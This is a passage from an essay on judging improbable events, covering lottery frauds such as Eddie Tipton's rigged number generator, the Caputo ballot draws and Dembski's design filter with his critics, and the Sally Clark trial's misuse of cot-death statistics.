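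A woman who claimed $12.5 million in 2004 could not explain where her ticket came from, and signed a declaration that she had no brother and no connection to any retailer. According to Marin, the corporation then discovered that her brother managed the store that had issued the ticket, and paid her anyway. A manager complained by email that the case still bothered him. The new chief executive replied that in an earlier job he had issued licences to people he knew were "dirty" because he could not prove that they were. In September 2010 the police charged the woman, her brother and their father. Hundreds of people then applied for the prize, and in January 2011 it went to seven construction workers who could answer every question about their lottery-buying habits.

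Another store owner, Hafiz Malik, had cashed a $5.7 million ticket that belonged to four friends. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and went to prison. The full extent of the thefts is still unknown. In the Ombudsman of Ontario's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007), Marin said that his office had pieced together five cases in which retailers lied, worth about $15 million, out of $100 million that insiders had collected. A later forensic audit found that sellers had won far more prizes than the records showed.

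The balls and computers drew the numbers by chance, and the dishonesty came afterwards, when someone decided who would present the ticket.

### Eddie Tipton's number generator

In the Hot Lotto case, the draw itself was rigged. Several American states ran the game jointly, and a ticket bought in Des Moines, Iowa, on 23 December 2010 won a jackpot advertised at $16.5 million. The win raised no suspicion until people tried to collect the prize. Nearly a year later, a man from Quebec tried to claim it but could not show that the ticket was his. Lawyers for a trust in Belize then presented the ticket less than two hours before the deadline, but the trust withdrew its claim when officials insisted on knowing who was behind it.

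In October 2014 investigators published a store video of the purchase. The Gazette reports that in less than a week an employee of the Maine lottery identified the buyer as Eddie Tipton. Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the draw, and he had written software for its number generators.

*Iowa Lottery chief* (Lynch, 2015) reports on a legislative hearing in April 2015, when it was still unclear whether Tipton had been lucky or had fixed the draw. The secrecy could not settle the question, because it was about equally probable either way. Lottery employees were not allowed to play, so an employee who had won honestly would also have needed someone else to collect the money. His job, however, put him close to the case in the second row of the table.

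The prosecutors added evidence of means and opportunity. According to midpage (2017), which summarises the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling, Tipton had access to the machines on 20 November 2010, the camera footage had gaps, and someone later wiped the machines. Witnesses recognised the voice on the store recording as his. The prosecution argued that he had installed a program that erased itself after use. A jury convicted him in July 2015, but his lawyer Dean Stowers called the tampering theory pure speculation, as the ABA Journal reports. Stowers had a point about the machines. A self-erasing program and a fair draw both leave no trace, so the missing program was not evidence for either.

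The physical evidence came from Wisconsin. In September 2015 investigators seized three generators that the state had used for its Megabucks game and then kept in locked storage. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what analysts found on them. One file differed from the version that the association had submitted for outside checking. The altered file took over the draw when three conditions held:

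- it was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year;
- the time was after 8 p.m.;
- the day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

It then calculated the winning numbers from things an insider could know in advance, such as the machine's name and how many numbers would be drawn.

Four Megabucks draws between December 2007 and December 2010 met the conditions. The analysts recreated those conditions on the original machines and got the same winning numbers all four times. A properly working generator would match one past Megabucks draw with probability 1 in 13,983,816, and all four with probability 1 in 3.8 × 10²⁸. Unlike Arbuthnot's number, this one deserves weight as evidence, because the altered file made a match certain and the winning numbers were on record before anyone ran the test.

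Looking at the winning numbers, or testing them for randomness, would have revealed very little. The numbers for 29 December 2007 were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, which look like any others, and more than 300 draws in those three years were not rigged.

Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes, who had collected the 2007 jackpot, told investigators under an agreement that Tipton gave him index cards with sets of numbers and said his tickets had to cover the draw of 29 December. They tried again in 2010, but Rhodes lost his nerve and played only some of the sets, leaving out the winning one. An accomplice making a deal has reasons to say what prosecutors want to hear, but evidence from the machines independently confirmed that the draws on both dates were predictable.

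The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that Tipton admitted in court to supplying winning numbers for jackpots in Colorado in 2005, Wisconsin in 2007, Kansas in 2010 and Oklahoma in 2011. The Colorado and Oklahoma jackpots both fell on 23 November, which is day 327 of an ordinary year. His brother won a share of the Colorado prize. A single winner who knew Tipton would have been weak evidence of rigging, but a series of winners who all knew the programmer, on dates written into his code, almost rules out luck.

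In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out one of the 2015 convictions and sent the other back for retrial, citing time limits and jury instructions. It found enough evidence for a jury to consider the surviving charge of trying to redeem the ticket. Tipton pleaded guilty that summer in a wider agreement and received a sentence of up to 25 years. He later sued to overturn it, saying he had been pressured to plead, but the test of the Wisconsin machines does not depend on his guilty plea.

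Tipton said that he had written the code into the software in 2005 or 2006, so the prosecutors at his trial seem to have identified the right man but been wrong about his method. The altered file made the winning numbers certain on the chosen dates, which is necessity in the sense used here, and the file was that way because Tipton had altered it.

### A double winner in New Jersey

Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery twice within four months in 1985 and 1986. News reports put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. Kolata (1990) describes an analysis of the case by the Harvard statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller. The figure is correct for a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two particular draws. But nobody had picked out Adams before she won, and the newspapers would have reported any double winner in the same way. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue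 University calculated that the probability of somebody, somewhere in the United States, winning twice was better than 1 in 30 over four months and better than even over seven years.

If an event has probability p at each of N independent opportunities, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

When N is much larger than 1/p, this probability is close to 1, however small p is. Diaconis and Mosteller called this the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* gives their wording as "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". Something that happens to one person in a million each day should happen to 250 people a day in a country of 250 million.

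Suppose, using invented but modest figures, that a country has 1,000 past jackpot winners who each still buy ten tickets a week, and that each ticket has a 1 in 5 million chance of a jackpot. In seven years they buy 3.64 million tickets, so the expected number of second jackpots is 0.73 and the chance of at least one is 52%. Over four months the chance is about 1 in 30. There are many opportunities because past winners keep playing and a second win by any of them would count.

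This makes a double winner unsurprising, but it does not show that Adams was lucky, since there may be crooked double winners too. If one jackpot in 10,000 is crooked, 1,000 winners include 0.1 crooked ones on average. If one in ten of those would risk winning again under their own name, we should expect 0.01 crooked double winners and 0.73 honest ones, a ratio of about 1 to 73. Fraud would be much more likely if Adams had worked for the lottery or lied about where she bought her tickets. Kolata's account contains nothing like this, so luck is by far the better explanation, although nobody has proved it as investigators proved the tampering in Wisconsin.

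### Patterns noticed after the draw

In September 2009 the Bulgarian lottery produced the same six numbers in two successive draws, and the sports minister ordered an investigation. Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* gives the statistician David Hand's explanation, that there are many lotteries and they hold draws year after year. Any draw can also match any other, which makes a repeat more likely. In a game that picks six numbers from 49, about 4,400 draws contain 9.7 million pairs, enough for an even chance that at least two draws match. A lottery with two draws a week reaches that many draws in about 42 years.

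Back-to-back repeats are much rarer. A hundred such lotteries would produce one about every 1,300 years on average, so the chance of seeing one within fifty years is only about 1 in 27. The event is therefore fairly surprising even given the law of truly large numbers. Some striking result becomes nearly certain only when we also count other events that would have made the news, such as a repeat within a month, a double winner or a neat pattern in the numbers. Dembski has a formal rule for counting other lotteries, but even without one, someone clearly has to decide what to include.

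A Philippine draw of 1 October 2022, discussed in *How math can reveal lottery fraud*, shows how much depends on that decision. The winning numbers were 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, and 433 people had chosen all six. Any set of six numbers from 55 has a probability of 1 in 28,989,675. Nine sets consist of the first six multiples of some number, so the chance of drawing one of them is 1 in 3.2 million. There are 275 evenly spaced sets, such as 4, 11, 18, 25, 32 and 39, so the chance of drawing one of those is 1 in 105,000. Nobody had settled on either class before the draw. A hundred lotteries of this size, each with two draws a week, would produce an evenly spaced result about once in ten years.

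The number of winners looks even more suspicious, but the way people choose numbers can explain it. If players chose at random, 433 winners would require about 12.6 billion tickets. But people often pick numbers that are easy to remember or make a pattern on the slip, so some sets have hundreds of regular players and most have none. Once the multiples of nine had come up, many winners were to be expected whether or not the draw was fair. The likelihood ratio for the number of winners is therefore close to 1, unless the riggers had tipped off hundreds of people. Old ticket records could test that, since regular players would have chosen the same numbers in earlier weeks.

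A rigger who wanted the money would also have had good reason to avoid these numbers, because they meant sharing the jackpot and attracting attention. Tipton's scheme produced irregular sets of numbers that few other people were likely to hold. Given what is known about the draw, the pattern is, if anything, slight evidence against rigging for profit.

Some rigged draws do produce a pattern. In April 1980, Pennsylvania's daily three-digit game came up 666. The announcer, Nick Perry, and his accomplices had weighted all the balls except the fours and sixes, which left eight likely results. Their scheme gave 666 a probability of about 1 in 8, against 1 in 1,000 in a fair draw, so the result was about 125 times more likely if the draw was rigged. With a prior probability of rigging of 1 in 10,000, the odds would still be about 80 to 1 against it, even assuming we knew which digits they would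 use. Unusual betting alerted the authorities. The conspirators had to bet on the eight combinations before the draw, which nobody would have had a reason to do in a fair game.

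## The Essex County ballots: Dembski's filter and its critics

Unlike the Wisconsin number generator, the ballot draws in Essex County, New Jersey, could not be rerun. The county clerk drew lots to decide which party went on the top line of the ballot, a position that politicians believed brought in votes. From 1961 the clerk was Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat, and by August 1984 the Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws. William Dembski made Caputo the leading example for his method of inferring design, and his critics have used the example against him.

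### What the court decided

The last of the 41 draws took place on 13 August 1984. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985) recounts it as the Republican witnesses remembered it. Caputo stood behind a counter and a glass partition. He folded two slips of paper, one for each party, put them into plastic capsules less than an inch long, dropped the capsules into a box and shook it. Then he drew one out, opened it and said "Democrat". The witnesses complained that he had turned his body so they could not see the details. One of them, the Republican campaign manager David Wildstein, writes in *Ballot Draw Day* (2026) that he suspected Caputo of freezing one capsule or denting it with a fingernail, but still does not know the trick.

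Mary Mochary, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, and other Republicans sued to have the draw set aside and lost. The trial judge held that Caputo had followed the statute as far as anyone could show, and found no evidence of fraud. On 22 July 1985 the Supreme Court upheld that result by six votes to none. The justices doubted that Caputo had fully complied with the statute, but thought it too late for a remedy because the election was long over. They rejected chance as an explanation, writing that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance". They recommended that the clerk remove the barrier, face the witnesses and show them both slips. Justice Robert Clifford agreed with the outcome but would have made these steps compulsory.

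Fitelson and colleagues wrongly write that Caputo was "brought up on charges" and that the judges found against him. Nobody had charged him, and he won the case. They also say that he had held the job for 41 years, but he was in his 24th. Dembski corrects the verdict in his reply, *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus, but repeats that Caputo had faced charges of fraud. Clifford wrote that the finger pointed at "the system", not at Caputo, who had not made all 41 draws himself.

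If each draw was fair, all 2⁴¹ possible sequences of winners were equally likely. The Democrats win at least 40 times in 42 of them: one clean sweep and 41 sequences with a single Republican win. The probability is therefore 42/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 52 billion, which the court rounded to 1 in 50 billion. Caputo's side accepted the arithmetic but disputed which draws to count. They wanted to count only draws from 1968 onward, when the law required capsules instead of paper cards, and to leave out three years in which deputies had drawn. On that count, Caputo had drawn the Democrats first 14 times out of 14, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

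### Dembski's explanatory filter

Dembski, in *The Design Inference* (1998), accepts that improbable things happen by chance all the time. He proposes a procedure, the explanatory filter, for picking out those that did not. Someone who wants to explain an event asks three questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the event highly probable in the circumstances? If so, attribute it to regularity, Dembski's word for necessity.
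2. If not, does it have an intermediate probability, of the kind we expect chance to produce in ordinary life? If so, attribute it to chance.
3. If its probability is small, does it also fit a specification? If so, attribute it to design. If not, attribute it to chance.

Dembski justifies the order of his filter by Occam's razor, since he regards regularity as the simplest kind of explanation and design as the most complicated. In the Caputo case, he sets regularity aside because Caputo said he drew capsules from a container, which Dembski considers one of the most reliable ways to randomise. He then eliminates chance and names cheating as the best remaining explanation.

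Dembski says the court followed the same steps. Metanexus' *Wrongly Inferred Design* reports that he has defended the method as a "rational reconstruction" of something people commonly do. But the justices never discussed whether an innocent fault in the procedure could have produced the run. They rejected chance and then asked how to make the next draw easier to watch.

### Specification

A specification is a pattern that someone could describe without knowing the outcome. An archer shows skill by hitting the bull's-eye a hundred times on a target painted beforehand, but not by painting a target around each arrow after shooting.

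People noticed the pattern in Caputo's draws only afterwards, so Dembski needs a test for patterns identified after the event. The background knowledge that suggests the pattern must not change the probability of the outcome under the chance hypothesis, which prevents anyone from using the result to construct the pattern. That knowledge must also make the pattern reasonably easy to work out. Finally, the pattern must be improbable under chance, because otherwise "some sequence of Democrats and Republicans" would qualify, and every record fits that.

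Dembski lists five facts about the Caputo case: Caputo was a Democrat, he would have liked his party to come first, he controlled the draw, officials in his position had cheated before, and fair draws would favour each party about equally often. Anyone could work out from these facts what cheating might look like, such as a Democratic win in every draw or in all but one. Dembski contrasts this with a sequence he made by tossing a coin, with 20 Democratic wins and 21 Republican ones. That exact sequence has the same probability as Caputo's, 1 in 2.2 trillion, but the five facts would not lead anyone to write it down.

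### How small is small enough

Dembski's threshold depends on how many opportunities there were for such an event to happen, or for someone to specify one. Like the statisticians who explained the double lottery winner, he asks how probable it is that the event happens at least once in n opportunities. He treats its probability p as small enough to eliminate chance only when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ < 1/2

For a small p, this means n has to be below about 0.69/p. At 1 in 52 billion, the filter rules out chance for Caputo's record unless there have been about 36 billion comparable careers. At 1 in 16,384, the limit is only about 11,400 careers. The United States has roughly 3,100 counties, so if all of them chose ballot positions this way, four generations of clerks would exceed that limit and the filter would no longer rule out chance.

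When nobody can say what to count, Dembski uses a universal bound. He estimates that the universe contains at most 10⁸⁰ elementary particles, that a particle can change state at most 10⁴⁵ times a second, and that the universe is far younger than 10²⁵ seconds. Anyone who specifies an event must consist of at least one particle and undergo at least one change, so there can be no more than 10⁸⁰ × 10⁴⁵ × 10²⁵ = 10¹⁵⁰ specifications in all of history. Applying the threshold of one half to that number gives a bound of 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰. Caputo's record is far more probable than that, since a clerk would have to draw the Democrats 500 times in a row to fall below the bound.

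The Caputo verdict therefore depends on a count of comparable cases, and Dembski allows that count to vary with the needs of the person making it. In one of his examples, a journal editor who expects at most 1.2 million relevant experiments should require a probability below about 1 in 1.7 million. A researcher who wants to keep chance results out of every scientific journal for a thousand years should require one below 1 in 7 × 10¹⁵. On the same evidence, Caputo's 1 in 52 billion meets the editor's standard but not the researcher's.

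### The critics' case

Fitelson and colleagues object mainly that the filter, like other eliminative inferences, lets its user infer design without estimating the likelihood of design. The step for regularity has a similar fault. Comets return rarely, so a user who judges a comet's return by its rarity would reject regularity, even though Newton's mechanics predicts the return precisely.

Dembski's critics also object that the filter requires a complete list of chance processes. To eliminate chance as a category, the user must eliminate every chance hypothesis, and Dembski says that we need to know beforehand which probability distributions might have been operating. Anyone who admits that the list may have gaps can therefore never infer design. This is too strict even for a defender of design. In 1802 the English theologian William Paley argued that someone who finds a watch on a heath should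 infer a watchmaker. That person can reach the conclusion by comparing a watchmaker with random physical processes, without surveying everything else that could happen on a heath.

Lotteries show that the threshold can fail in both directions. Suppose Jones holds one of 10,000 tickets and wins. If nobody ever holds another lottery, his win had one opportunity to occur, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the user of the filter must reject chance, provided the win is specified. Yet nobody has any reason to suspect Jones. If there are instead 7,000 such lotteries, each with one named player like Jones, the probability that at least one of them wins is just over a half, so the user must accept chance. Fitelson and colleagues point out that the user must do so even if the man who ran the draw was Jones's cousin, whom they name Nicholas Caputo.

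Dembski could answer the example of the single lottery by denying that Jones's win fits a specification, since nothing singled Jones out beforehand. Fitelson and colleagues think his conditions are too weak to support that answer, because anyone can meet them by listing all 10,000 ticket holders. The example of the cousin is harder to answer. The organiser's connection to Jones matters in the same way as an insider's win did. If organisers like him rig one draw in 1,000, and half of those riggings would favour Jones, the odds are about 5 to 1 that he rigged this one. Dembski's threshold depends on the total number of lotteries, but holding thousands more would multiply the honest wins by organisers' cousins and the crooked ones by the same factor, leaving the odds at 5 to 1.

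Dembski defends the figure of one half by saying that a person who believes the chance hypothesis should predict that the event will not happen, and is caught in a "probabilistic inconsistency" when it does. Fitelson and colleagues reply with an urn that contains either 10% or 1% green balls, from which someone draws ten balls and gets seven green. Under both hypotheses most of the balls drawn should have been other colours, but one hypothesis is true, and the draw is about 7.5 million times more probable if 10% of the balls are green. As with the London births, a rule that rejects whatever makes the evidence improbable can reject every hypothesis on a complete list. They object to the universal bound on similar grounds, since a limit on how many events anyone can specify does not limit how improbable those events may be according to a well-tested theory.

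Elsberry's review of the book, also titled *The Design Inference*, proposes a different filter that ends in a category for unknown causes. It attributes an event to design only if the event resembles things we already know agents have made. Any event that doesn't match chance, a known law, or known design stays unexplained until someone learns more. The New Jersey justices reached a similar position on Caputo.

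### Comparing the likelihoods

Fitelson and colleagues would settle the case by comparing how probable each explanation makes the record. If Caputo cheated and gave Democrats a 0.98 probability of winning each draw, the exact record has probability 0.98⁴⁰ × 0.02, or about 0.0089, whichever draw the Republicans won. If the draws were fair, its probability is 1/2⁴¹. The likelihood ratio is about 2 × 10¹⁰ in favour of cheating.

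Someone who knows only that the Democrats won exactly 40 draws gets the same ratio. The Republican win could fall in any of 41 places, which multiplies both probabilities by 41. The court's description, "at least 40", raises the ratio to 4.2 × 10¹⁰ because it also includes 41 Democratic wins, which did not happen and which a cheat is much more likely to produce than a fair draw is.

| Hypothesis | Probability of a Democrat in each draw | Probability of the exact record | Likelihood ratio against fair draws |
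|---|---|---|---|
| Fair draws | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Cheating, rarely relaxed | 0.98 | 0.0089 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cheating, less consistent | 0.9 | 0.0015 | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| Honest use of a wheel with one Republican slot in 38 | 0.974 | 0.0091 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| A device that can only produce Democrats | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A likelihood ratio must still be combined with a prior. If only one clerk in a million would rig these draws, the full record gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 for cheating over fair draws. With the 14 draws that Caputo's side preferred, the likelihood ratio falls to about 12,000. The odds would then be about 12 to 1 for cheating if one clerk in a thousand would do it, and 80 to 1 against if one in a million would. So it mattered which draws were counted, even though either record would be unlikely by chance.

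The last row of the table rules out strict necessity. Dembski illustrates regularity with a double-headed coin, but such a coin could never have given the Republicans their one win. An honest clerk using the roulette wheel that Fitelson and colleagues imagine could have produced that result, and the wheel explains the record slightly better than cheating does. Further draws would not distinguish this clerk from a cheat with the same success rate, because draws can show a bias but not its source.

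We use background knowledge to dismiss the wheel. Witnesses saw a box and capsules, and an honest clerk would be unlikely to choose a wheel. Fitelson and colleagues add that Dembski departs from his own procedure here. The filter's first question is how probable the event is, but he rejects regularity because the hypothesis of an innocent bias is improbable.

Some innocent biases are less far-fetched than a wheel. A clerk who always put the Democratic capsule in last, shook the box feebly and took the top capsule could produce a long Democratic run without meaning to. Telling this from fraud would require a different kind of evidence, such as draws from a new box or by another person. Wildstein reports that after 1985 Caputo let his deputy draw, and that the Democrats won her draws too. This counts against a trick that only Caputo could perform, but it fits equally well with a faulty procedure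 that the whole office followed or a fraud that more than one person knew about.

### Dembski's reply

In his reply, Dembski argues that comparing likelihoods tacitly depends on specification. Before we can say how probable the evidence is, we have to decide which event's probability to calculate, and he thinks that event must be the whole set of outcomes that fit the suspicious pattern. But the Caputo figures show that the exact sequence is enough, since grouping it with the 40 other sequences that have a single Republican win does not change the comparison.

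Dembski has a better point when he says that design hypotheses seldom come with definite probabilities. Nobody measured the 0.98 figure, and someone who had seen the results could easily have picked it to fit them. The imprecision does little harm in this case, because spreading the probability evenly over every success rate from one half to certainty still gives a ratio of about 2.6 billion to 1. However, that range assumes a cheating Caputo would have favoured the Democrats, which we believe because we know something about politicians. Dembski complains that a hypothesis such as "God designed living organisms" gives no comparable figures. Fitelson and colleagues agree, and conclude that defenders of that hypothesis have work to do before anyone can test it.

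In another of Dembski's examples, one urn is half white balls and the other is 70% white, and someone reports drawing a thousand white balls in a row, replacing the ball each time. The likelihoods favour the 70% urn by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁶. Dembski says that the sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either urn, and most people would surely agree. But we reach that conclusion by thinking of a third hypothesis, such as that someone picked out white balls on purpose, which makes the report almost certain. Even if that hypothesis had a tiny prior probability, the report would make it more probable than a random draw from either urn. In the example with the green balls, we knew that one of the two hypotheses was true. Dembski's example does show that someone who compares only two hypotheses may overlook a much better one, and that a tiny likelihood for both is a good reason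 to look further.

Dembski's last argument is that we recognise designers' work even though they innovate and we cannot predict what they will do. Archaeologists do identify some objects as tools without knowing their purpose, but they know a good deal about people who make tools and about how stones break by themselves. Dembski relies on the same sort of knowledge in his treatment of Caputo. Four of his five facts concern what Caputo wanted, what he was able to do, or what similar officials had done, and Dembski calls the results "cheating patterns". The specification depends on an estimate of what a cheat would produce, which is the likelihood of design.

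### The second edition

Dembski and the computer scientist Winston Ewert published a second edition of *The Design Inference* in 2023. By then Dembski defined a specification as a pattern with a short description. *The Success of Mathematics in Advancing Intelligent Design*, which he wrote while the new edition was being prepared, gives the examples of a thousand coin tosses that all land heads, or that spell out the opening of *Hamlet* in computer code. The new edition uses a measure called algorithmic specified complexity, which is the length of a string of symbols minus the length of its description, both in bits, so a long string with a short description scores highly.

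Caputo's record illustrates the measure. It is 41 bits long, with one bit for each draw. It could be described as "at most one Republican win", followed by a number identifying which of the 42 sequences that fit this rule occurred. The number takes log₂ 42, or about 5.4, bits, and stating the rule takes another c bits. The score is 41 − 5.4 − c, or 35.6 − c. Since 2^35.6 is about 52 billion, the score is the old probability converted to bits, minus c.

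Subtracting the description's length is an improvement. Fewer than 2ᵏ strings have descriptions shorter than k bits, so the probability that fair draws produce one of them is below 2ᵏ/2⁴¹. This holds even if nobody thought of the pattern until afterwards, so it answers the objection about the archer who paints targets around his arrows. But the length of the string measures improbability only if the draws were fair. On the roulette wheel, the record's improbability is 6.8 bits, and subtracting the same description leaves almost nothing. The measure also leaves out motive. If Caputo, a Democrat, had drawn the Republicans 40 times out of 41, the score would be the same, although a cheat working for his own party would be far less likely than a fair draw to produce that record.

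Joe Felsenstein, an evolutionary biologist, questioned which probabilities to use in his 2024 review of the book on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb. Dembski's main target is evolution, where the alternative to design is natural selection, which builds adaptations in steps. Felsenstein's post on the same blog, *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information*, traces how the criterion changed. In 2002 Dembski relied on how rare a well-adapted organism would be among random ones, but that rarity does not show that selection could not produce it. By 2005 he had defined chance to include selection. This fixed the problem, but it meant that a biologist had to show that an adaptation was improbable even with selection before applying the criterion. Ewert conceded this point in 2014.

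The new measure does not solve the problem, as Felsenstein argues in the second part of the review, *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star*. In the book's worked example, Dembski and Ewert consider how probable a protein would be if amino acids joined at random, but they do not work out the length of the protein's description or explain why selection could not build up a high score gradually. They answer that biologists who appeal to unspecified pathways are offering mere possibilities. Their demand for detail is fair, but the filter is supposed to eliminate every relevant chance hypothesis, and nobody thought of the explanation for the London births for more than 150 years.

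The philosopher Joseph Cosgrove criticised specified complexity on other grounds in a 2024 paper in *Synthese*, which Felsenstein summarises in *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026). Dembski and Ewert borrow mathematics about computer programs that generate a string. Cosgrove argues that nobody can tell the shortest such program from a random string, because neither can be compressed further, and so nobody can recognise specified complexity by finding such a program. Dembski and Ewert often use phrases such as "binds ATP" in place of programs, but such phrases cannot generate anything. Felsenstein thinks that Cosgrove, too, leaves out the connection with survival. A whale that grew up to look exactly like a sequoia tree would score very highly but would not live long.

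## The trial of Sally Clark: two improbable explanations compared

The New Jersey justices never had to say what had produced Caputo's run of Democrats, but in November 1999 a jury at Chester, in north-west England, had to decide whether Sally Clark, a solicitor, had killed her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old, and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks old. Each had collapsed while she was alone with him. The pathologist, Alan Williams, at first attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection, but after examining Harry he decided that both deaths were unnatural. The jury convicted Clark of both murders by ten votes to two.

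Doctors gave most of the evidence, and they disagreed. According to *R v Clark* (2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining why she was later freed, two of the prosecution's own experts would have listed the cause of both deaths as "unascertained". The jurors also heard a number that was much easier to grasp than this disagreement when Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician appearing for the prosecution, told them that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million.

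### Where the number came from

A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is one that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. Meadow was using a government-funded study of about 470,000 births in five regions between 1993 and 1996, in which roughly 1 baby in 1,300 died this way. The risk was higher if someone in the household smoked, if nobody earned a wage, or if the mother was under 27 and already had a child. None of this applied to the Clarks, and for families like theirs the study estimated the risk at 1 in 8,543. Meadow multiplied that figure by itself:

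1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He added that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years running.

Even the 1 in 8,543 figure was uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, Philip Dawid guessed that it rested on about four deaths in families with none of the three risk factors. So few cases would also have been consistent with a rate three times as high, which gives about 1 in 9 million when squared. The researchers had also chosen the three factors using the same data they used to estimate the risks, which tends to make estimates look more precise than they are.

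### Multiplying as if the deaths were unrelated

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Squaring 1 in 8,543 therefore assumes that a baby whose brother died of SIDS is at no greater risk than any other baby in a similar family. Coin tosses are independent in this way, but brothers share parents, genes and a home, so the second baby's risk may be higher.

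Suppose, with invented figures, that one family in a hundred has an unrecognised condition that gives each baby a 1 in 200 chance of dying, and that the risk in other families is low enough to keep the average at 1 in 8,543. After a first death, the probability that the family has the condition rises from 1% to about 43%. Under these assumptions, a family's chance of losing two babies is about 1 in 3.9 million, nearly nineteen times Meadow's figure, although neither death caused the other.

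Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) did a similar calculation in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*. They grouped an imaginary 100 million births by how many of the three known risk factors each had, and assumed that deaths within each group were independent. Even so, a baby born after a cot death in the family had a risk of 1 in 679, about twice the average, because such families tend to come from the high-risk groups. If every bereaved family had another baby, there would be 102 double cot deaths, or about one every seventeen months at 700,000 births a year. Meadow's "once in a hundred years" was wrong even if he was right about independence, because he applied a figure for low-risk families to every birth in the country.

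For a family with none of the three factors, multiplying is correct only if the children share no other risks. Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, defended Meadow on this point. He quoted several SIDS researchers who believed that later children were not at higher risk, and pointed out that bereaved parents take extra care. He thought any increase in risk was at most fourfold, which would make the chance of two deaths in such a family at most 1 in 18 million.

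Later evidence counts against treating the two deaths as independent. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, a study of more than 2.6 million Danish births, found a higher rate of SIDS among siblings than in the general population. The European Society of Cardiology's *Siblings of Cot Death Victims Have Four Times SIDS Risk* (2018) describes what seem to be early results of the same research. But known risk factors, which the Clarks did not have, may account for much of this increase. Campbell and colleagues concluded that nobody knows how much further the risk rises in a particular family.

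### The prosecutor's fallacy

If the figure of 1 in 73 million had been correct, it would have been the probability that an innocent mother in such a family loses two babies to cot death. Some newspapers reported it as the probability that Clark's babies had died naturally, which would make her almost certainly guilty. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) identified this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence.

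English courts already knew the fallacy from DNA cases. If one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, an innocent suspect has a 1 in a million chance of matching it. But about sixty people in a country of sixty million would match, so a suspect with no other evidence against them is very probably innocent. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal had allowed appeals over this error and set guidelines for presenting DNA evidence.

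At Clark's first appeal, in 2000, the judges accepted that the 73 million figure was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but dismissed the appeal because they thought the other evidence was overwhelming. The judges at her second appeal, in 2003, suspected that the figure and the comparison with the Grand National had strongly influenced the jury, although the trial judge had warned against convicting on statistics. They also objected that the figure combined two deaths on which the jury had to reach separate verdicts. If the jurors decided that one baby had not died of SIDS, the figure for two SIDS deaths was irrelevant to the other baby's death.

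### How rare is double murder?

Meadow's calculation also left out the probability of murder, which Dawid worked out by the same method. In 1996, 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of 1 in 2.15 billion that two babies in a family are murdered. If 1 in 73 million were small enough to rule out cot death, 1 in 2.15 billion would rule out murder with even more confidence. Critics see the same omission in arguments that infer a designer from the improbability of the physical constants.

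Two babies in one family rarely die, whatever the cause. Once two have died, only the relative probabilities of the possible causes matter. Dawid illustrated this with invented figures of 1 in 5 million for double SIDS and 1 in 15 million for double murder. Among 150 million families like the Clarks, about 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to murder. If those are the only possible causes, 30 of the 40 families that lost two babies lost them to SIDS, a probability of three in four.

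The next step, under Bayes's theorem, is to multiply the odds of murder against SIDS by the likelihood ratio of the medical evidence. If the signs found on the bodies would appear in 1 in 20 double murders and 1 in 100 double SIDS cases, the ratio is 5. The odds of 3 to 1 for SIDS then become 5 to 3 for murder. This is a 62.5% probability of murder, well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Several people have tried to replace the invented figures with real ones, and they made very different assumptions:

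- In a 2002 paper that Sesardic discusses, Dawid took the murder rate as 7 in 642,093 births, or about 1 in 92,000, and squared both rates. He acknowledged that squaring was dubious, but thought that if it was allowed for SIDS it should be allowed for murder.
- The mathematician Ray Hill, in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004), used about 30 infant killings a year, or 1 in 21,700 births. As Sesardic reports, he put the probability of a second killing after a first at 0.0078. He found double SIDS about ten times as likely as double murder, according to CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician*.
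- Helen Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, an article in a mathematics magazine, rounded an earlier estimate of Hill's for double SIDS to 1 in 100,000. She assumed that double murders were a tenth as common as single ones, which she thought was too high.
- Sesardic assumed that 10% of deaths recorded as SIDS were undetected killings, that a parent who had killed one baby had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the next, and that SIDS deaths were independent.

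The last column below applies Dawid's ratio of 5 to every estimate, although Hill's and Joyce's comparisons left out the medical evidence.

| Estimate | Double SIDS | Double murder | Odds of SIDS to murder | Probability of murder after medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid's illustration | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 15 million | 3 to 1 | 63% |
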